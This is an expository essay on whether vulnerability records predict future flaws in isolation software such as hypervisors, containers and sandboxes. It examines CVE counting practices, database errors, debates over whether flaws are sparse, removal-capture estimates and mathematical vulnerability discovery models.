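# Does a Record of Past Vulnerabilities Predict Future Flaws in Isolation Software?

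## What isolation software does and what its vulnerability record contains

Isolation software keeps programs that share a computer from reading or altering one another's data or tampering with the machine itself. Cloud companies depend on it because one physical server may run work for dozens of unrelated customers, and only software separates them. Like nearly all code, isolation software contains mistakes, and some of them let a hostile program through. When researchers find such a mistake, it usually ends up on a public list. A product's vulnerability record consists of the flaws reported in it so far, with their dates and severity. Buyers often compare products by these records and take a short one as a sign of safety. Whether they are right depends on what a record measures.

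### Four ways to keep programs apart

The most basic barrier is the kernel, the core of an operating system such as Linux or Windows. The kernel runs in a privileged processor mode, with access to all memory and every device, while ordinary programs run in a restricted mode. The kernel also gives each running program, or process, its own map of memory, so that one process cannot address another's data. To open a file or send a message over the network, a process makes a system call, which switches the processor to kernel code that checks permissions and does the work. Linux has several hundred of these calls, and a hostile program can use any of them to send unexpected input to privileged code.

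A hypervisor works one level down, running several virtual machines on one physical machine, each with a complete operating system, including its own kernel. When a virtual machine tries to do something that would affect the real hardware, the processor hands control to the hypervisor, which often works with software that imitates disks and network cards. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine must still get past the hypervisor. Its interface is usually narrower than the system-call interface, though the imitated devices can add a lot of code that an attacker can target.

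A container is a group of processes. The host's kernel gives the group a private view of files, network and other processes, and limits its use of memory and processor time. Containers start fast and add little overhead, but they all share the host's kernel instead of running their own, so one flaw in that kernel can expose every container on the host.

A sandbox limits the access that code running inside it has to the host. Web browsers, for example, run the code of web pages in processes that have dropped permission to open files. Some sandboxes filter system calls, and others handle them with a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program.

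An escape is a breach in which code inside a virtual machine, container or sandbox gains control outside it. Many flaws in isolation software only crash the host or leak some data. The barriers also overlap, which makes their records harder to interpret. A Linux kernel flaw that lets an attacker escape a container goes into the kernel's record, not the container software's.

### The life of one flaw

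A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break a security rule the software is meant to enforce. In *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, a Cambridge dissertation, Ozment (2007) adds that the rule may be implicit, so a shared system with no access control is still vulnerable if one user can read another's private files. Ozment also counts each instance of a mistake separately, which public lists do not always do, so a programmer who copies faulty code into a second place has created two vulnerabilities.

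Ozment also names the dates in a flaw's life. Suppose a programmer at a hypervisor company writes code for a virtual network card and forgets to check the length of incoming data, so an overlong message overwrites neighbouring memory. The flaw's injection date is the day this code enters the company's repository, and its release date is the day the company ships the first version that contains it. The flaw then belongs to the latent pool, the vulnerabilities in a product that nobody has found.

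Two years later a researcher finds the flaw. If a criminal had found it first, it might have stayed secret for a long time. She reports it to the company, and both keep it secret while the company works on a patch. When Ozment was writing, CERT/CC, an American body that passes reports on to vendors, limited such embargoes to 45 days. After that its policy was to publish the flaw whether or not a patch was ready, barring special circumstances.

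The flaw then needs a CVE, an identifier for one publicly listed vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) let authorised organisations assign CVEs. Many of these organisations supply the affected products, and the supplier often has the first opportunity to assign the CVE. In the invented case, the company assigns a CVE to its own flaw and publishes the entry on the day it releases the patch. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then copies the entry and adds details such as the affected versions.

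Customers remain exposed until their operator installs the patch, which may require restarting machines that other people are using. Attackers can study the announcement in the meantime. Ozment cites the Zotob worm, whose author released it five days after a Windows vulnerability became public. The installation date matters most to a customer, but CVE entries don't include it.

The discovery date is usually missing too. Ozment notes that some vendors work on a flaw for months or years before they publish it, so the date in the NVD can be more than a year late. A cluster of entries in one spring may come from searches done over several earlier seasons.

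### What a count depends on

Four things determine how many entries a product collects in a year: the latent pool, the search effort, how easy the flaws are to find with current methods, and the rules for reporting and counting. A simple formula shows how they combine:

expected entries = N × p × r

N is the number of latent flaws. Searchers find a share p of them during the year, and p rises with search effort and with how easy the flaws are to find. Each flaw found produces an average of r public entries, where r depends on the rules for recording them. An observer sees only the total number of entries, N × p × r.

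Suppose two hypervisors each have ten flaws added to their vulnerability records in a year. Hypervisor A began the year with 200 flaws and few people examined it, while Hypervisor B began with 20 and many skilled people searched it. The companies fix every flaw the searchers find and add no new ones.

| | Hypervisor A | Hypervisor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws at the start of the year | 200 | 20 |
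| Share found during the year | 5% | 50% |
| Entries in the record | 10 | 10 |
| Flaws left at the end | 190 | 10 |
| Expected entries next year, same search | 9.5 | 5 |
| Expected entries next year, if searchers find half | 95 | 5 |

A and B have equal records, but A has nineteen times as many flaws left. People would discover the difference only if they searched A as hard as they had searched B.

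In practice nobody knows p. Ozment describes search effort as the number of searchers, their skill and the hours they work, and he knew of no database that recorded these accurately for each flaw. Some researchers have used a product's number of users as a stand-in. Ozment objects that the share of users who hunt for flaws may not be constant, since searchers may pick whatever is popular among their peers or in the news. A few people can then change a count. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) describes a pair of researchers who caused a huge spike in the entries for a single product from 2012 on. Christey and Martin, who maintained large vulnerability databases themselves, also mention an opposite case, in which a prominent finder of flaws in industrial control systems stopped publishing details and kept them for his new business. That would make those systems look better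 without any change to their code.

Flaws can become easier to find without more effort, because a new technique can reveal ones that years of skilled work missed. Even a simple technique can do this. Christey and Martin recall that in August 2008 one researcher used a rudimentary method to find so many flaws of a single type that the spike stood out in ten years of data.

AI tools are now having a similar effect on the whole list. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that organisations had published more than 67,000 CVEs by mid-September 2026, with AI-assisted research driving the volume, and cites a forecast of 96,000 for the year. The count had passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). Some of these flaws are surely in new code, but any increase that comes from better searching is a change in p and doesn't show that the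 software got worse.

The rules for counting flaws affect r. Christey and Martin point out that one database may give ten flaws a single identifier while another gives them ten. The CVE list has also changed its own rules. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), a draft for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the method used at the time, under which five flaws of the same type in the same version of a product shared one CVE if one person published them within a day. The current rules of the CVE Program tell assigners to consider whether each flaw can be fixed independently, so the same five flaws could now get five entries. The rules also forbid applying changes to old entries, so a long record contains entries counted in different ways. The supplier's practices also affect the count. Linux's rose sharply after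 its developers began to assign their own CVEs in 2024.

Some flaws never enter the list. An older version of the *CVE Counting Rules* from MITRE, which runs the list, excludes any vulnerability that its finder means to keep private, so a company that finds and quietly fixes its own mistakes can keep a short record. The list can also include flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented CVEs had nevertheless reached the US government's official database.

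Even a perfect count of vulnerabilities would give a crash the same weight as an escape. Severity scores help distinguish them, but Christey and Martin warn that analysts often score a vague report as if it had the worst possible impact, so poor reporting can make a product look more dangerous than it is.

### One browser, several counts

The choice of database can change the answer even when the product and the period stay the same. The clearest demonstration is a study of Firefox, a web browser whose developers keep unusually open records. In *Which is the Right Source for Vulnerability Studies?*, Massacci and Nguyen started with the security advisories of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and followed their links to Mozilla's bug tracker and to the NVD. They then searched the history of the source code for the change that repaired each bug. If the repair deleted or replaced lines, they traced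 those lines back to the revision that introduced them, which let them identify every version of Firefox that had shipped with the flaw.

For Firefox 2.0, Mozilla's own sources gave 253 security bugs and the combined data gave 423. Mozilla's sources therefore lacked 170 of the 423, or about 40%. (The paper speaks of missing 68%, which is roughly the excess measured against the smaller number.)

The gap arises because an advisory names the version in which Mozilla fixed a bug but leaves out the older versions that contain the same code. Once Mozilla stops supporting a version, newly found bugs count only against its successors. The old version's total stops growing because people have stopped checking it. On a graph, this looks just like depletion, in which the number of latent flaws falls because people fix them faster than they add new ones.

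Combining the data changed the apparent trend as well as the totals. Between Firefox 2.0 and 3.0, the number of security bugs fell by 25% in Mozilla's sources and by about half in the combined data. Version 3.0 was still new, so neither figure was final. The figure of 423 is also an estimate. Where a fix only added lines, the researchers had to assume when the flaw began. When the NVD listed a version that their main method had ruled out, they kept it if the flaw could have begun early enough to affect that version. Keeping these versions raises the total, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, given how advisories treat old versions.

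Vulnerabilities are hard to count partly because there are several defensible ways to count the same flaw. Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, describe a memory flaw in Firefox 13 that appears as one advisory, three entries in the bug tracker and three in the NVD.

The NVD's list of affected versions also contains errors. Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *The (Un)Reliability of NVD Vulnerable Versions Data*, became suspicious because the NVD traced almost every flaw in the first twelve versions of Google's Chrome browser back to version 1.0, which would mean that later versions introduced almost no new flaws. They were able to check 167 of 539 entries against Chrome's source code, and 134 of those listed the wrong versions. The pattern disappeared in the corrected data. The accuracy of the other 372 entries remains unknown,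 mostly because the researchers could not find the fixes in Chrome's own repository.

The right source depends on the purpose. Advisories are enough for an administrator who wants to know how often a supplier will issue patches. Someone who wants to know how many flaws a given version contained also needs the source history, which outsiders cannot get for a closed product.

### Three questions in one

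"Does the record predict future flaws?" can mean at least three things, and the same evidence can support answering yes to one and no to another.

The easiest question to answer from the record is whether the same product will keep producing flaws at the same rate. This doesn't require knowing how many flaws remain undiscovered, provided that their number, the search effort, the methods and the rules all change slowly. The prediction would hold for Hypervisor A, which would have ten entries one year and nine or ten the next. But this steady rate shouldn't reassure its customers, because it comes from a weak search of a large pool of flaws and would end as soon as a better search method arrived.

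If one product attracts more people looking for flaws than another, or splits its flaws into more entries, it will have the longer record whatever the quality of its code. Its record may well stay longer if the attention lasts. Ranking the products by past flaws would then be a good guide to how many patches each will need, but not to which is safer. Ozment once proposed that customers use mathematical models of vulnerability discovery to compare the security of two systems, but in his dissertation he calls that proposal premature.

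How strongly a clean record suggests that few flaws remain depends almost entirely on the search behind it. If searchers have a chance p of finding any given flaw, and finding one has no bearing on finding another, the chance that they find none of N flaws is (1 − p)^N. If a product has ten flaws, a search that catches each flaw half the time would find none about once in a thousand tries, so an empty result is strong evidence that the product has fewer than ten. A search that catches each flaw one time in a hundred would find none 90% of the time, so an empty result gives a buyer almost no information. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since a searcher who finds one mistake often looks for others like it. Ozment found such dependence among some types of flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The value of p also depends on the methods available at the time. For a flaw that no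 current method can detect, p is zero, so failed searches are no evidence that it is absent.

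## Theoretical arguments over whether a program can run out of flaws

A falling number of vulnerability reports is good news only if the pool of undiscovered flaws can shrink. Security researchers have argued about whether it can since at least 2004, when Eric Rescorla asked whether finding security holes was a good idea. They usually frame the question as whether flaws in software are sparse or dense.

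### Sparse, dense or both

The terms "sparse" and "plentiful" come from a debate over whether the US National Security Agency should report the flaws it finds, so that vendors fix them for everyone, or keep them secret and use them to break into foreign computers. Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, argued that the right policy depends on how common flaws are. If they are sparse, each repair leaves every adversary with one fewer flaw to exploit, including any who already knew about it. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different flaws, and repairing one makes it no harder for a criminal to find another.

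The security researcher Dan Geer addressed the question that year in a keynote at the Black Hat conference (the text is on Kill Screen). Geer said that removing one flaw is a real improvement if a program has six, but has no detectable value if it has 6,000. As with Hypervisors A and B, a buyer can't tell from the vulnerability record alone which case applies.

Geer believed flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy and publish every one on the market. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but some were much easier to find than others, so two searchers would often find the same one. Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers found it independently within two days of each other.

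Robert Graham offered a third answer in 2016 on the blog Errata Security. He argued that years of research can make flaws sparse in a particular program, such as the Chrome browser. But the world has so much code, and it changes so fast, that this work barely reduces the global total. Part of his evidence was that a flaw in an iPhone could earn its finder a million dollars, whereas fifteen years earlier Windows flaws were so easy to find that the NSA didn't need to buy them. Higher prices are evidence that flaws have become harder to find and use, but not necessarily that there are fewer of them. Graham's distinction between one program and all software is still useful to anyone choosing a hypervisor, because the global total has no bearing on that choice.

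Geer (2019) cites a finding by the code-analysis firm Veracode of 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a program of a million lines would have roughly 100, which falls between Geer's two extremes.

Whether flaws seem sparse also depends on what it costs to find them. The April 2014 Slashdot essay *Bug Bounties Don't Help If Bugs Never Run Out* describes an "infinite bug threshold", a price above which there is always another flaw worth finding. If the black market pays less than that, a manufacturer can outbid it and run out of flaws to buy after a manageable number. If the black market pays more, attackers will always find another flaw. Cheaper searching presumably lowers the threshold. The 2026 essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits* forecasts that AI will move discovery from sparse to dense sampling, and that this will eventually favour defenders.

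### Estimating the pool from two searches

In principle, two searches of the same program are enough to estimate how many flaws it has. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, borrowed a method called removal-capture from wildlife biologists. To count the frogs in a pond, for example, biologists catch as many as they can in a fixed time and take them away, then hunt again for the same length of time. If the second catch is much smaller, the first must have removed a large part of the population.

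Let N be the number of flaws at the start and p the share that each search finds. If people fix every flaw found in the first search, the two catches are:

n1 = p × N

n2 = p × (N − n1)

Dividing the second line by the first eliminates the unknown p and gives n2/n1 = 1 − n1/N. Rearranging this gives the estimate:

N = n1² / (n1 − n2)

In Geer's example, the first hunt finds 78 flaws. The second also finds 78, of which 57 are new and 21 were already found by the first. The estimated total is 78 × 78 / 21, or about 290, so each hunt found about 27% of the flaws and about 155 remain.

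The method assumes that the population changes only through the removals and that each hunt catches the same fraction of it. For software, the second assumption requires equal skill, time and tools, and small departures from it can change the estimate greatly. If the second team had worked a little harder or been lucky, and found 67 flaws instead of 57, the estimate would have been 553. If both teams had found 78, the formula would have divided by zero. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) describes two searches of Firefox, in which one AI model found 22 flaws and a later model found 271. For those searches, the formula would give a total of about minus two flaws.

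A less obvious error arises when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose a product has 100 easy flaws, each with a 70% chance of turning up in a search, and 1,000 hard ones, each with a 1% chance. The first search finds about 80 flaws, and a second search with the same effort finds about 31, mainly because most of the easy ones are gone. The formula then estimates a total of about 130 flaws, which would leave about 20 to find, but about 990 remain. A sharp fall in discoveries can therefore mean that people have found most of the flaws their methods find easily.

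The assumption of a fixed population of flaws is just as doubtful when developers keep changing the software. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) says that a related estimate, based on the overlap between two searches, applies to static code and may have little value if developers add flaws quickly. Geer nevertheless suggested treating a product's stream of patches as a long removal-capture study. A steady flow of patches might mean that flaws are too dense for removals to make a difference, though Geer added that one patch may fix several flaws.

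### An argument from the limits of computation

Some researchers have tried to settle whether a program can run out of flaws without counting them. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that any modern deployed program always has more undiscovered flaws. Spring starts from the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on itself and then did the opposite of the result, making the result wrong.

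Spring applies this result to security with a hypothetical function, v(m, n, i), which gives 1 if state i of program m, running on input n, is secure and 2 if it is vulnerable. A state is a snapshot of the whole machine at one moment. Defining v for every state requires knowing how many states there are. If the number is finite, the program stops, and if it is infinite, the program runs forever. Anyone who could compute v could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. So no general method can find all the vulnerable states of all programs.

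That part of the argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a particular hypervisor has endless flaws. Although no method works for every program, it may still be possible to check one program completely. Spring accepts that if someone has run a program on a given input and seen it stop, constructing v for that case involves no contradiction. A program may also be free of flaws even if nobody can prove it.

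Vulnerable states also differ from vulnerabilities. Every overlong message to the faulty virtual network card described earlier produces another vulnerable state, but one repair removes them all. Spring recognises this, noting that a single CVE usually covers a set of equivalent states. If each flaw needs its own repair, the finite code of one hypervisor version can hardly contain infinitely many flaws.

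Spring also argues that a proof about endless tapes applies to real computers, even though their memory is finite, because a program connected to a network can go on reading and writing indefinitely, so the network acts as the endless tape. The same would apply to a hypervisor that exchanges data with virtual machines for as long as it runs. Even for a program with no interface, Spring calculates that 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10^8,400,000,000 possible states, while cryptographers consider 10^77 possibilities too many to search. If a verification tool could replace each kilobyte of memory with one logical statement, more than 10^1,000,000 combinations would remain.

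Checking this many states one at a time is impossible, but a mathematical proof can cover a huge number of them at once. For example, a proof that a loop never writes past the end of its buffer holds for every input. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) reports computer scientist Adam Chlipala's argument that a proof permanently eliminates a category of bug instead of one instance at a time.

Spring agrees that proofs can eliminate particular classes of flaw. One of Spring's examples comes from isolation software. Microsoft uses formally verified code to read network messages in the Windows Virtual Switch, which connects virtual machines to networks. Spring also expects undiscovered flaws wherever a length field affects how a program reads its input, as in nearly all network protocols, but the switch's verified code seems to be at least a partial exception.

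Spring's remaining objection is that a proof covers only the properties someone chose to state. The design may be wrong, and verified code must still exchange data with unverified code. This is a good reason to distrust any claim that a product has no flaws left, even after years without a report. But the objection applies equally to almost every product, so it can't help a buyer choose between two hypervisors. Spring also says that if developers wrote programs in deliberately restricted languages, the number of vulnerable states would be finite, and verification could in principle remove them all.

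### A program built to have endless flaws

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, took a more direct approach and wrote a program with an unlimited supply of flaws. Their Vulnerability Factory is 622 lines long and begins with eleven functions, each containing one classic mistake. On every run it reads a counter n, writes a new module with five more flaws, compiles it as a separate library and adds one to the counter. The flaws vary with n. One is a buffer of 16 + n bytes with no length check, so module 7 has a 23-byte buffer and module 42 a 58-byte one. After k runs the total is:

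flaws = 11 + 5k

With enough runs, the number of flaws will exceed any limit a sceptic names. It takes 198 runs to exceed a thousand. Each flaw belongs to a type with many earlier CVEs, and a programmer can fix it without changing any other module. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos conclude that each could receive its own CVE.

An obvious objection is that the factory repeats a few mistakes with different numbers. One reply is that the CVE rules separate flaws by component, and that two related encryption libraries, OpenSSL and LibreSSL, routinely get separate CVEs for the same faulty pattern. Even if a reviewer rejected one of the five types, each run would still add four flaws. This reply is only partly convincing, because all the modules come from five templates in the factory's own code, and correcting those templates would prevent every future flaw. The factory has sixteen flaws if each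 repair its source code needs is counted as one.

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos also consider the objection that the program contains only eleven flaws until someone runs it. They answer that flaws lie in what a program does when it runs as well as in its source, and that a program can write more of itself because computers store code and data in the same memory. They also respond to the possible criticism that the result is meaningless because the flaws are deliberate. They argue that the CVE list doesn't distinguish deliberate flaws from accidental ones, and that one example is enough to prove such a program can exist.

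This argument successfully defends the theorem, but the theorem is about what kinds of software are possible. A single release of a hypervisor doesn't normally write a faulty new module each time it starts. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos concede that people may still be able to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular well-engineered program. Their factory is a better model of a product over many releases, where developers, rather than a generator, add the faulty code.

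### Why fast discovery may not empty the pool

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, includes both the supply of new flaws and their removal in one equation. If U is the number of latent flaws, then:

dU/dt = η − d − χ

The left side is the rate at which the pool grows or shrinks. New code, updates and configuration changes introduce flaws at the rate η, and searchers discover them at the rate d. Flaws disappear without being discovered at the rate χ, for example when developers delete an old virtual device. Faghani sets d = λU, where λ rises with search effort and better tools, so searchers discover flaws faster when the pool is larger. The equation describes the connected systems of a large organisation, but it applies equally well to one product.

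If η is zero, continued searching drains the pool. If η and χ are constant and η is the larger, the pool settles where gains and losses balance:

U = (η − χ) / λ

Doubling the search effort halves this level but can't bring it to zero.

Suppose a hypervisor starts with 200 undiscovered flaws. Each year, searchers find half of the remaining flaws, which is fast, and the company fixes everything they find. Its developers then add 20 flaws in new code. No flaws disappear in any other way.

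| Year | Latent flaws at the start | Found and fixed | Added | Latent flaws at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Long run | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The record falls from 100 entries a year to 25 in five years because the pool of undiscovered flaws is shrinking. It then levels off at about 20 a year, the rate at which developers add flaws. If a new tool then lets searchers find 90% of the pool each year, the record jumps to 36 entries, drops to about 22 the next year and soon returns to 20, while the pool at the start of each year falls from 40 to about 22. If searchers found only 5% a year, the pool would take decades to settle at 400, and the record would again be 20 entries a year. In the long run, the annual count depends on how fast developers add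 flaws and doesn't indicate how many remain undiscovered.

Geer's steady flow of patches could therefore instead come from a small pool of flaws that developers keep refilling. The equation also fits both kinds of record that Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite from earlier research: the decline in discoveries that Ozment and Schechter found in OpenBSD and the roughly constant rate that Rescorla saw in two web servers.

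Forecasting with the equation would require a value for η, which is hard to measure. Faghani suggests estimating it from how often a company releases software, how much its dependencies change and how many defects turned up after past releases. Faghani's simulations use invented values, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure it. Tracing flaws back through the source code, as Massacci and Nguyen did for Firefox, can show when they were introduced, but only for flaws that somebody has already found.

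The table also assumes that companies fix the flaws they find. In Faghani's model, discovered flaws join a backlog, and Sistany argues that this backlog is now the main problem because finding flaws has become so easy. A flaw that a company knows about and ships anyway is no longer latent but is still in the product, and it may never have appeared in the public record.

Mozilla says that Firefox's defects are finite and that people can now hope to find them all. The defects in a version that nobody changes are surely finite, and neither Spring's argument nor the Vulnerability Factory refutes this. But Mozilla also warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, which would probably raise η just as AI searches raise λ. If both doubled and no flaws disappeared in other ways, the pool of flaws would settle at the same size, and twice as many flaws would be recorded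 each year.

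## Mathematical models of vulnerability discovery

To produce a forecast, Faghani's equation needs the number of latent flaws and the rate at which developers add more, and nobody can observe either. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by using vulnerability discovery models, which are formulas for the expected number of vulnerabilities found by a given time after release. They fit a formula's constants to the dates in the vulnerability record, then extend the resulting curve into the future. Some of these curves level off, and the height where they do is an estimate of how many flaws people will ever find.

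### From reliability engineering to security

Most of the formulas come from reliability engineering, where engineers have used them since the late 1970s when testing new programs. The engineers record the time of each failure, fix the fault that caused it and test again. As they remove faults, failures come further apart, and they apply the formulas to the lengthening gaps to estimate how many faults remain and how much more testing the program needs.

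Vulnerabilities are a kind of fault, so substituting vulnerability reports for failures seemed natural. Ross Anderson proposed a curve for this purpose in 2002 but didn't test it on data. In 2004, Rescorla fitted two curves to the records of four operating systems, and Ozment reports that only Red Hat Linux's record gave an acceptable fit.

One of the models' two main results is the expected time until the next flaw is found, which would help a supplier decide how many engineers to keep free for patches and help an administrator plan restarts. The other, the estimated total number of flaws, is more interesting to a buyer, because subtracting the flaws found so far gives an estimate of how many remain undiscovered.

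However, a company that tests its own program knows who is testing it, for how long and with what inputs. Alhazmi and Malaiya point out in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* that outsiders find many vulnerabilities, and that their effort may rise and fall with the product's market share. Ozment adds that reliability tests are supposed to resemble ordinary use, whereas attackers deliberately supply input that no ordinary user would.

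### Five curves and their assumptions

In the formulas below, V(t) is the number of vulnerabilities found by time t after release.

The linear model is a straight line:

V(t) = a + ct

Searchers find c flaws per month forever, and a allows for flaws already on record at the start. The line has no theory behind it, and researchers use it mainly as a baseline for judging other models. It has no finite total. In Faghani's terms, it describes a product whose developers add flaws as fast as searchers find them. (Rescorla's "linear" model is a different one. Its discovery rate follows a straight line, so the number found follows a quadratic curve.)

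Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published their model in 1979:

V(t) = N(1 − e^(−bt))

Here N is the number of flaws at release, and b measures how quickly searchers find each one. The discovery rate, b(N − V), is proportional to the number of flaws left. This is Faghani's equation for a product that gains no new flaws and loses none before they are discovered. The curve is steepest at release and flattens as it approaches the finite total N.

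John Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model, from 1984, also starts steeply and slows down, but it never levels off:

V(t) = β₀ ln(1 + β₁t)

In the Goel-Okumoto model, all flaws are equally easy to find, so each discovery lowers the discovery rate by the same amount, b. In Musa's model, the rate after V discoveries is β₀β₁e^(−V/β₀), so each discovery lowers it by the same percentage. Early discoveries therefore lower the rate most, as one would expect if searchers find the easiest flaws first. Musa's model sets no limit on the total number of flaws, but the wait for each new one keeps growing.

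Anderson's thermodynamic model starts from a long series of tests. Whenever a test reveals a flaw, someone removes it, and nobody adds new ones. By analogy with thermodynamics, Anderson argued that after t tests the chance of the next one revealing a flaw is at most k/t, and he treated this upper limit as a reasonable approximation. A factor γ allows for users being less effective than in-house testers. The discovery rate is then k/(γt), which gives:

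V(t) = (k/γ) ln(Ct)

Some algebra shows why a discovery rate proportional to 1/t is plausible. If testers hit a particular flaw at an average rate r, it has a chance e^(−rt) of remaining undiscovered until time t, so it contributes re^(−rt) to the discovery rate. This contribution can't exceed 1/(et) for any value of r, because testers have probably found the easy flaws by time t and rarely hit the hard ones. Under Anderson's formula, every doubling of the time since release adds the same number of discoveries, so the total grows without limit. The formula doesn't apply at the moment of release, when the rate would be infinite.

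Alhazmi and Malaiya designed their logistic model specifically for vulnerabilities. It starts from the discovery rate:

dV/dt = AV(B − V)

The factor AV represents the growing attention that a product attracts as more people adopt it, and B − V represents the shrinking supply of flaws. Solving the equation gives an S-shaped curve:

V(t) = B / (1 + BCe^(−ABt))

Discovery starts slowly while searchers learn about the product, speeds up as it becomes popular, and slows down as users move to its successor. The rate peaks at AB²/4, when searchers have found half of B.

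The curve levels off at B, a finite total. Alhazmi and Malaiya say this happens both because fewer flaws remain and because people pay less attention to the product. B is therefore the number of flaws that people will eventually find, which may be much smaller than the number in the code. A hypervisor that researchers had abandoned could fit the curve perfectly and still have many undiscovered flaws.

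Malaiya and other colleagues later proposed two more S-shaped models, one based on the Weibull distribution and the other on a folded bell curve. The table includes both, as well as Rescorla's quadratic. In the last formula, erf is the error function, which gives areas under a bell curve.

| Model | Vulnerabilities found by time t | Finite total? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | a + ct | No |
| Rescorla's quadratic | Kt + St²/2 | No |
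| Goel-Okumoto | N(1 − e^(−bt)) | Yes, N |
| Musa's logarithmic | β₀ ln(1 + β₁t) | No |
| Anderson's thermodynamic | (k/γ) ln(Ct) | No |
| Alhazmi-Malaiya logistic | B / (1 + BCe^(−ABt)) | Yes, B |
| Weibull | N(1 − e^(−(t/β)^α)) | Yes, N |
| Folded | (N/2)[erf((t − τ)/(√2σ)) + erf((t + τ)/(√2σ))] | Yes, N |

The last column lists assumptions, not findings. Choosing the Goel-Okumoto or logistic model means assuming that a limit exists, so the data can only affect where it falls.

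### Why early data cannot fix the total

Suppose searchers find about 18 flaws in a new hypervisor in its first year and about 15 in its second. A Goel-Okumoto curve fits this record with either N = 100 and b = 0.20 or N = 200 and b = 0.094, and Musa's model fits it with β₀ = 90 and β₁ = 0.22.

| Flaws found after | Goel-Okumoto, N = 100 | Goel-Okumoto, N = 200 | Musa's logarithmic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
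| 1 year | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 years | 33 | 34 | 33 |
| 3 years | 45 | 49 | 46 |
| 5 years | 63 | 75 | 67 |
| 10 years | 86 | 122 | 105 |
| Eventually | 100 | 200 | No limit |
| Left after 2 years | 67 | 166 | No limit |

After two years the curves differ by about one flaw, while chance alone would typically move a count of 33 by about six in either direction, so no statistical test could show which curve is right. Yet one Goel-Okumoto curve implies that 67 flaws remain in the product, and the other implies 166. After five years, the gap between those two curves is still only about one and a half times the typical effect of chance. The gap becomes clear after ten years, but only if the code and the search effort have stayed the same throughout.

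A Goel-Okumoto curve is almost straight at first, with a slope of N × b, which is 20 for the smaller pool and 18.8 for the larger. Early data can therefore give a fairly good estimate of the product, but many pairs of N and b have the same product. They can be distinguished only once the curve bends, which takes years.

Models that fit the same vulnerability record can predict very different totals. Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted five models to the record of Windows XP, which had 88 known vulnerabilities about three and a half years after its release. Four of the models passed the usual test of fit. Of these, the Goel-Okumoto model predicted an eventual total of about 5,629 vulnerabilities and the logistic model predicted 107.5, while Musa's model and Rescorla's quadratic model set no upper limit on the total.

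The estimate of 5,629 flaws for Windows XP is especially doubtful, because the Goel-Okumoto model gave almost the same total for Windows 95 and Red Hat Linux 6.2. Three such different systems are unlikely to have had the same number of flaws. More likely, the fitting software barely moved N from its starting value, because the records were nearly straight lines, which determine only the product N × b. For Windows XP, that product is about two flaws a month, the rate at which people had been finding them.

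The logistic estimates have a different weakness, which is that, taken literally, they can imply that no flaws remain to be found. In *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems*, Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray applied the same model to Windows XP in the same year and estimated a total of 88 flaws, exactly the number already known. They nevertheless expected the count to rise significantly, perhaps until XP had about as many flaws per line of code as Windows 95 and 98, which would have meant a total of roughly 130 to 150.

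The model's other estimates of final totals were also close to the number of known vulnerabilities. It estimated 66 for Windows 98 and 164 for Red Hat Linux 7.1, both equal to the number known. For Windows NT 4.0 it estimated 154, although the paper lists 179 as known; the curve may have been fitted to an older count. When discoveries have begun to slow, the logistic model tends to estimate a final total close to the current count.

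### Why a good fit is weak evidence of good prediction

All of these logistic curves passed a goodness-of-fit test. Researchers in this field mostly use the chi-square test, which compares the observed number O with the number E on the curve for each month and adds up the differences:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

They use this sum to calculate a p-value, the probability that chance would produce differences at least as large if the curve were correct. A small p-value is a reason to reject the curve. Early studies accepted any curve with a p-value of at least 0.05, but Nguyen (2014) points out in *Empirical Methods for Evaluating Vulnerability Models* that a lack of strong evidence against a model doesn't mean the model is good.

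The test is even easier to pass because most studies fit the running total of flaws. Each month's total includes all the earlier flaws, so neighbouring points are correlated, and a smooth curve with two or three adjustable constants can stay close to all of them. This may help explain why so many published p-values are close to 1. Rescorla instead used the number of new flaws in each three-month period, and got an acceptable fit for only one operating system in four.

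A model's fit can also deteriorate. Nguyen compared several studies in which overlapping groups of researchers tested the logistic model, and found that its p-value for Windows 2000 fell from 0.44 in one study to 0.05 in a later one. For Windows 98, the p-values were 0.74, 0.21 and 1. Each study had tested the model at a single date, so its result applied only to that date.

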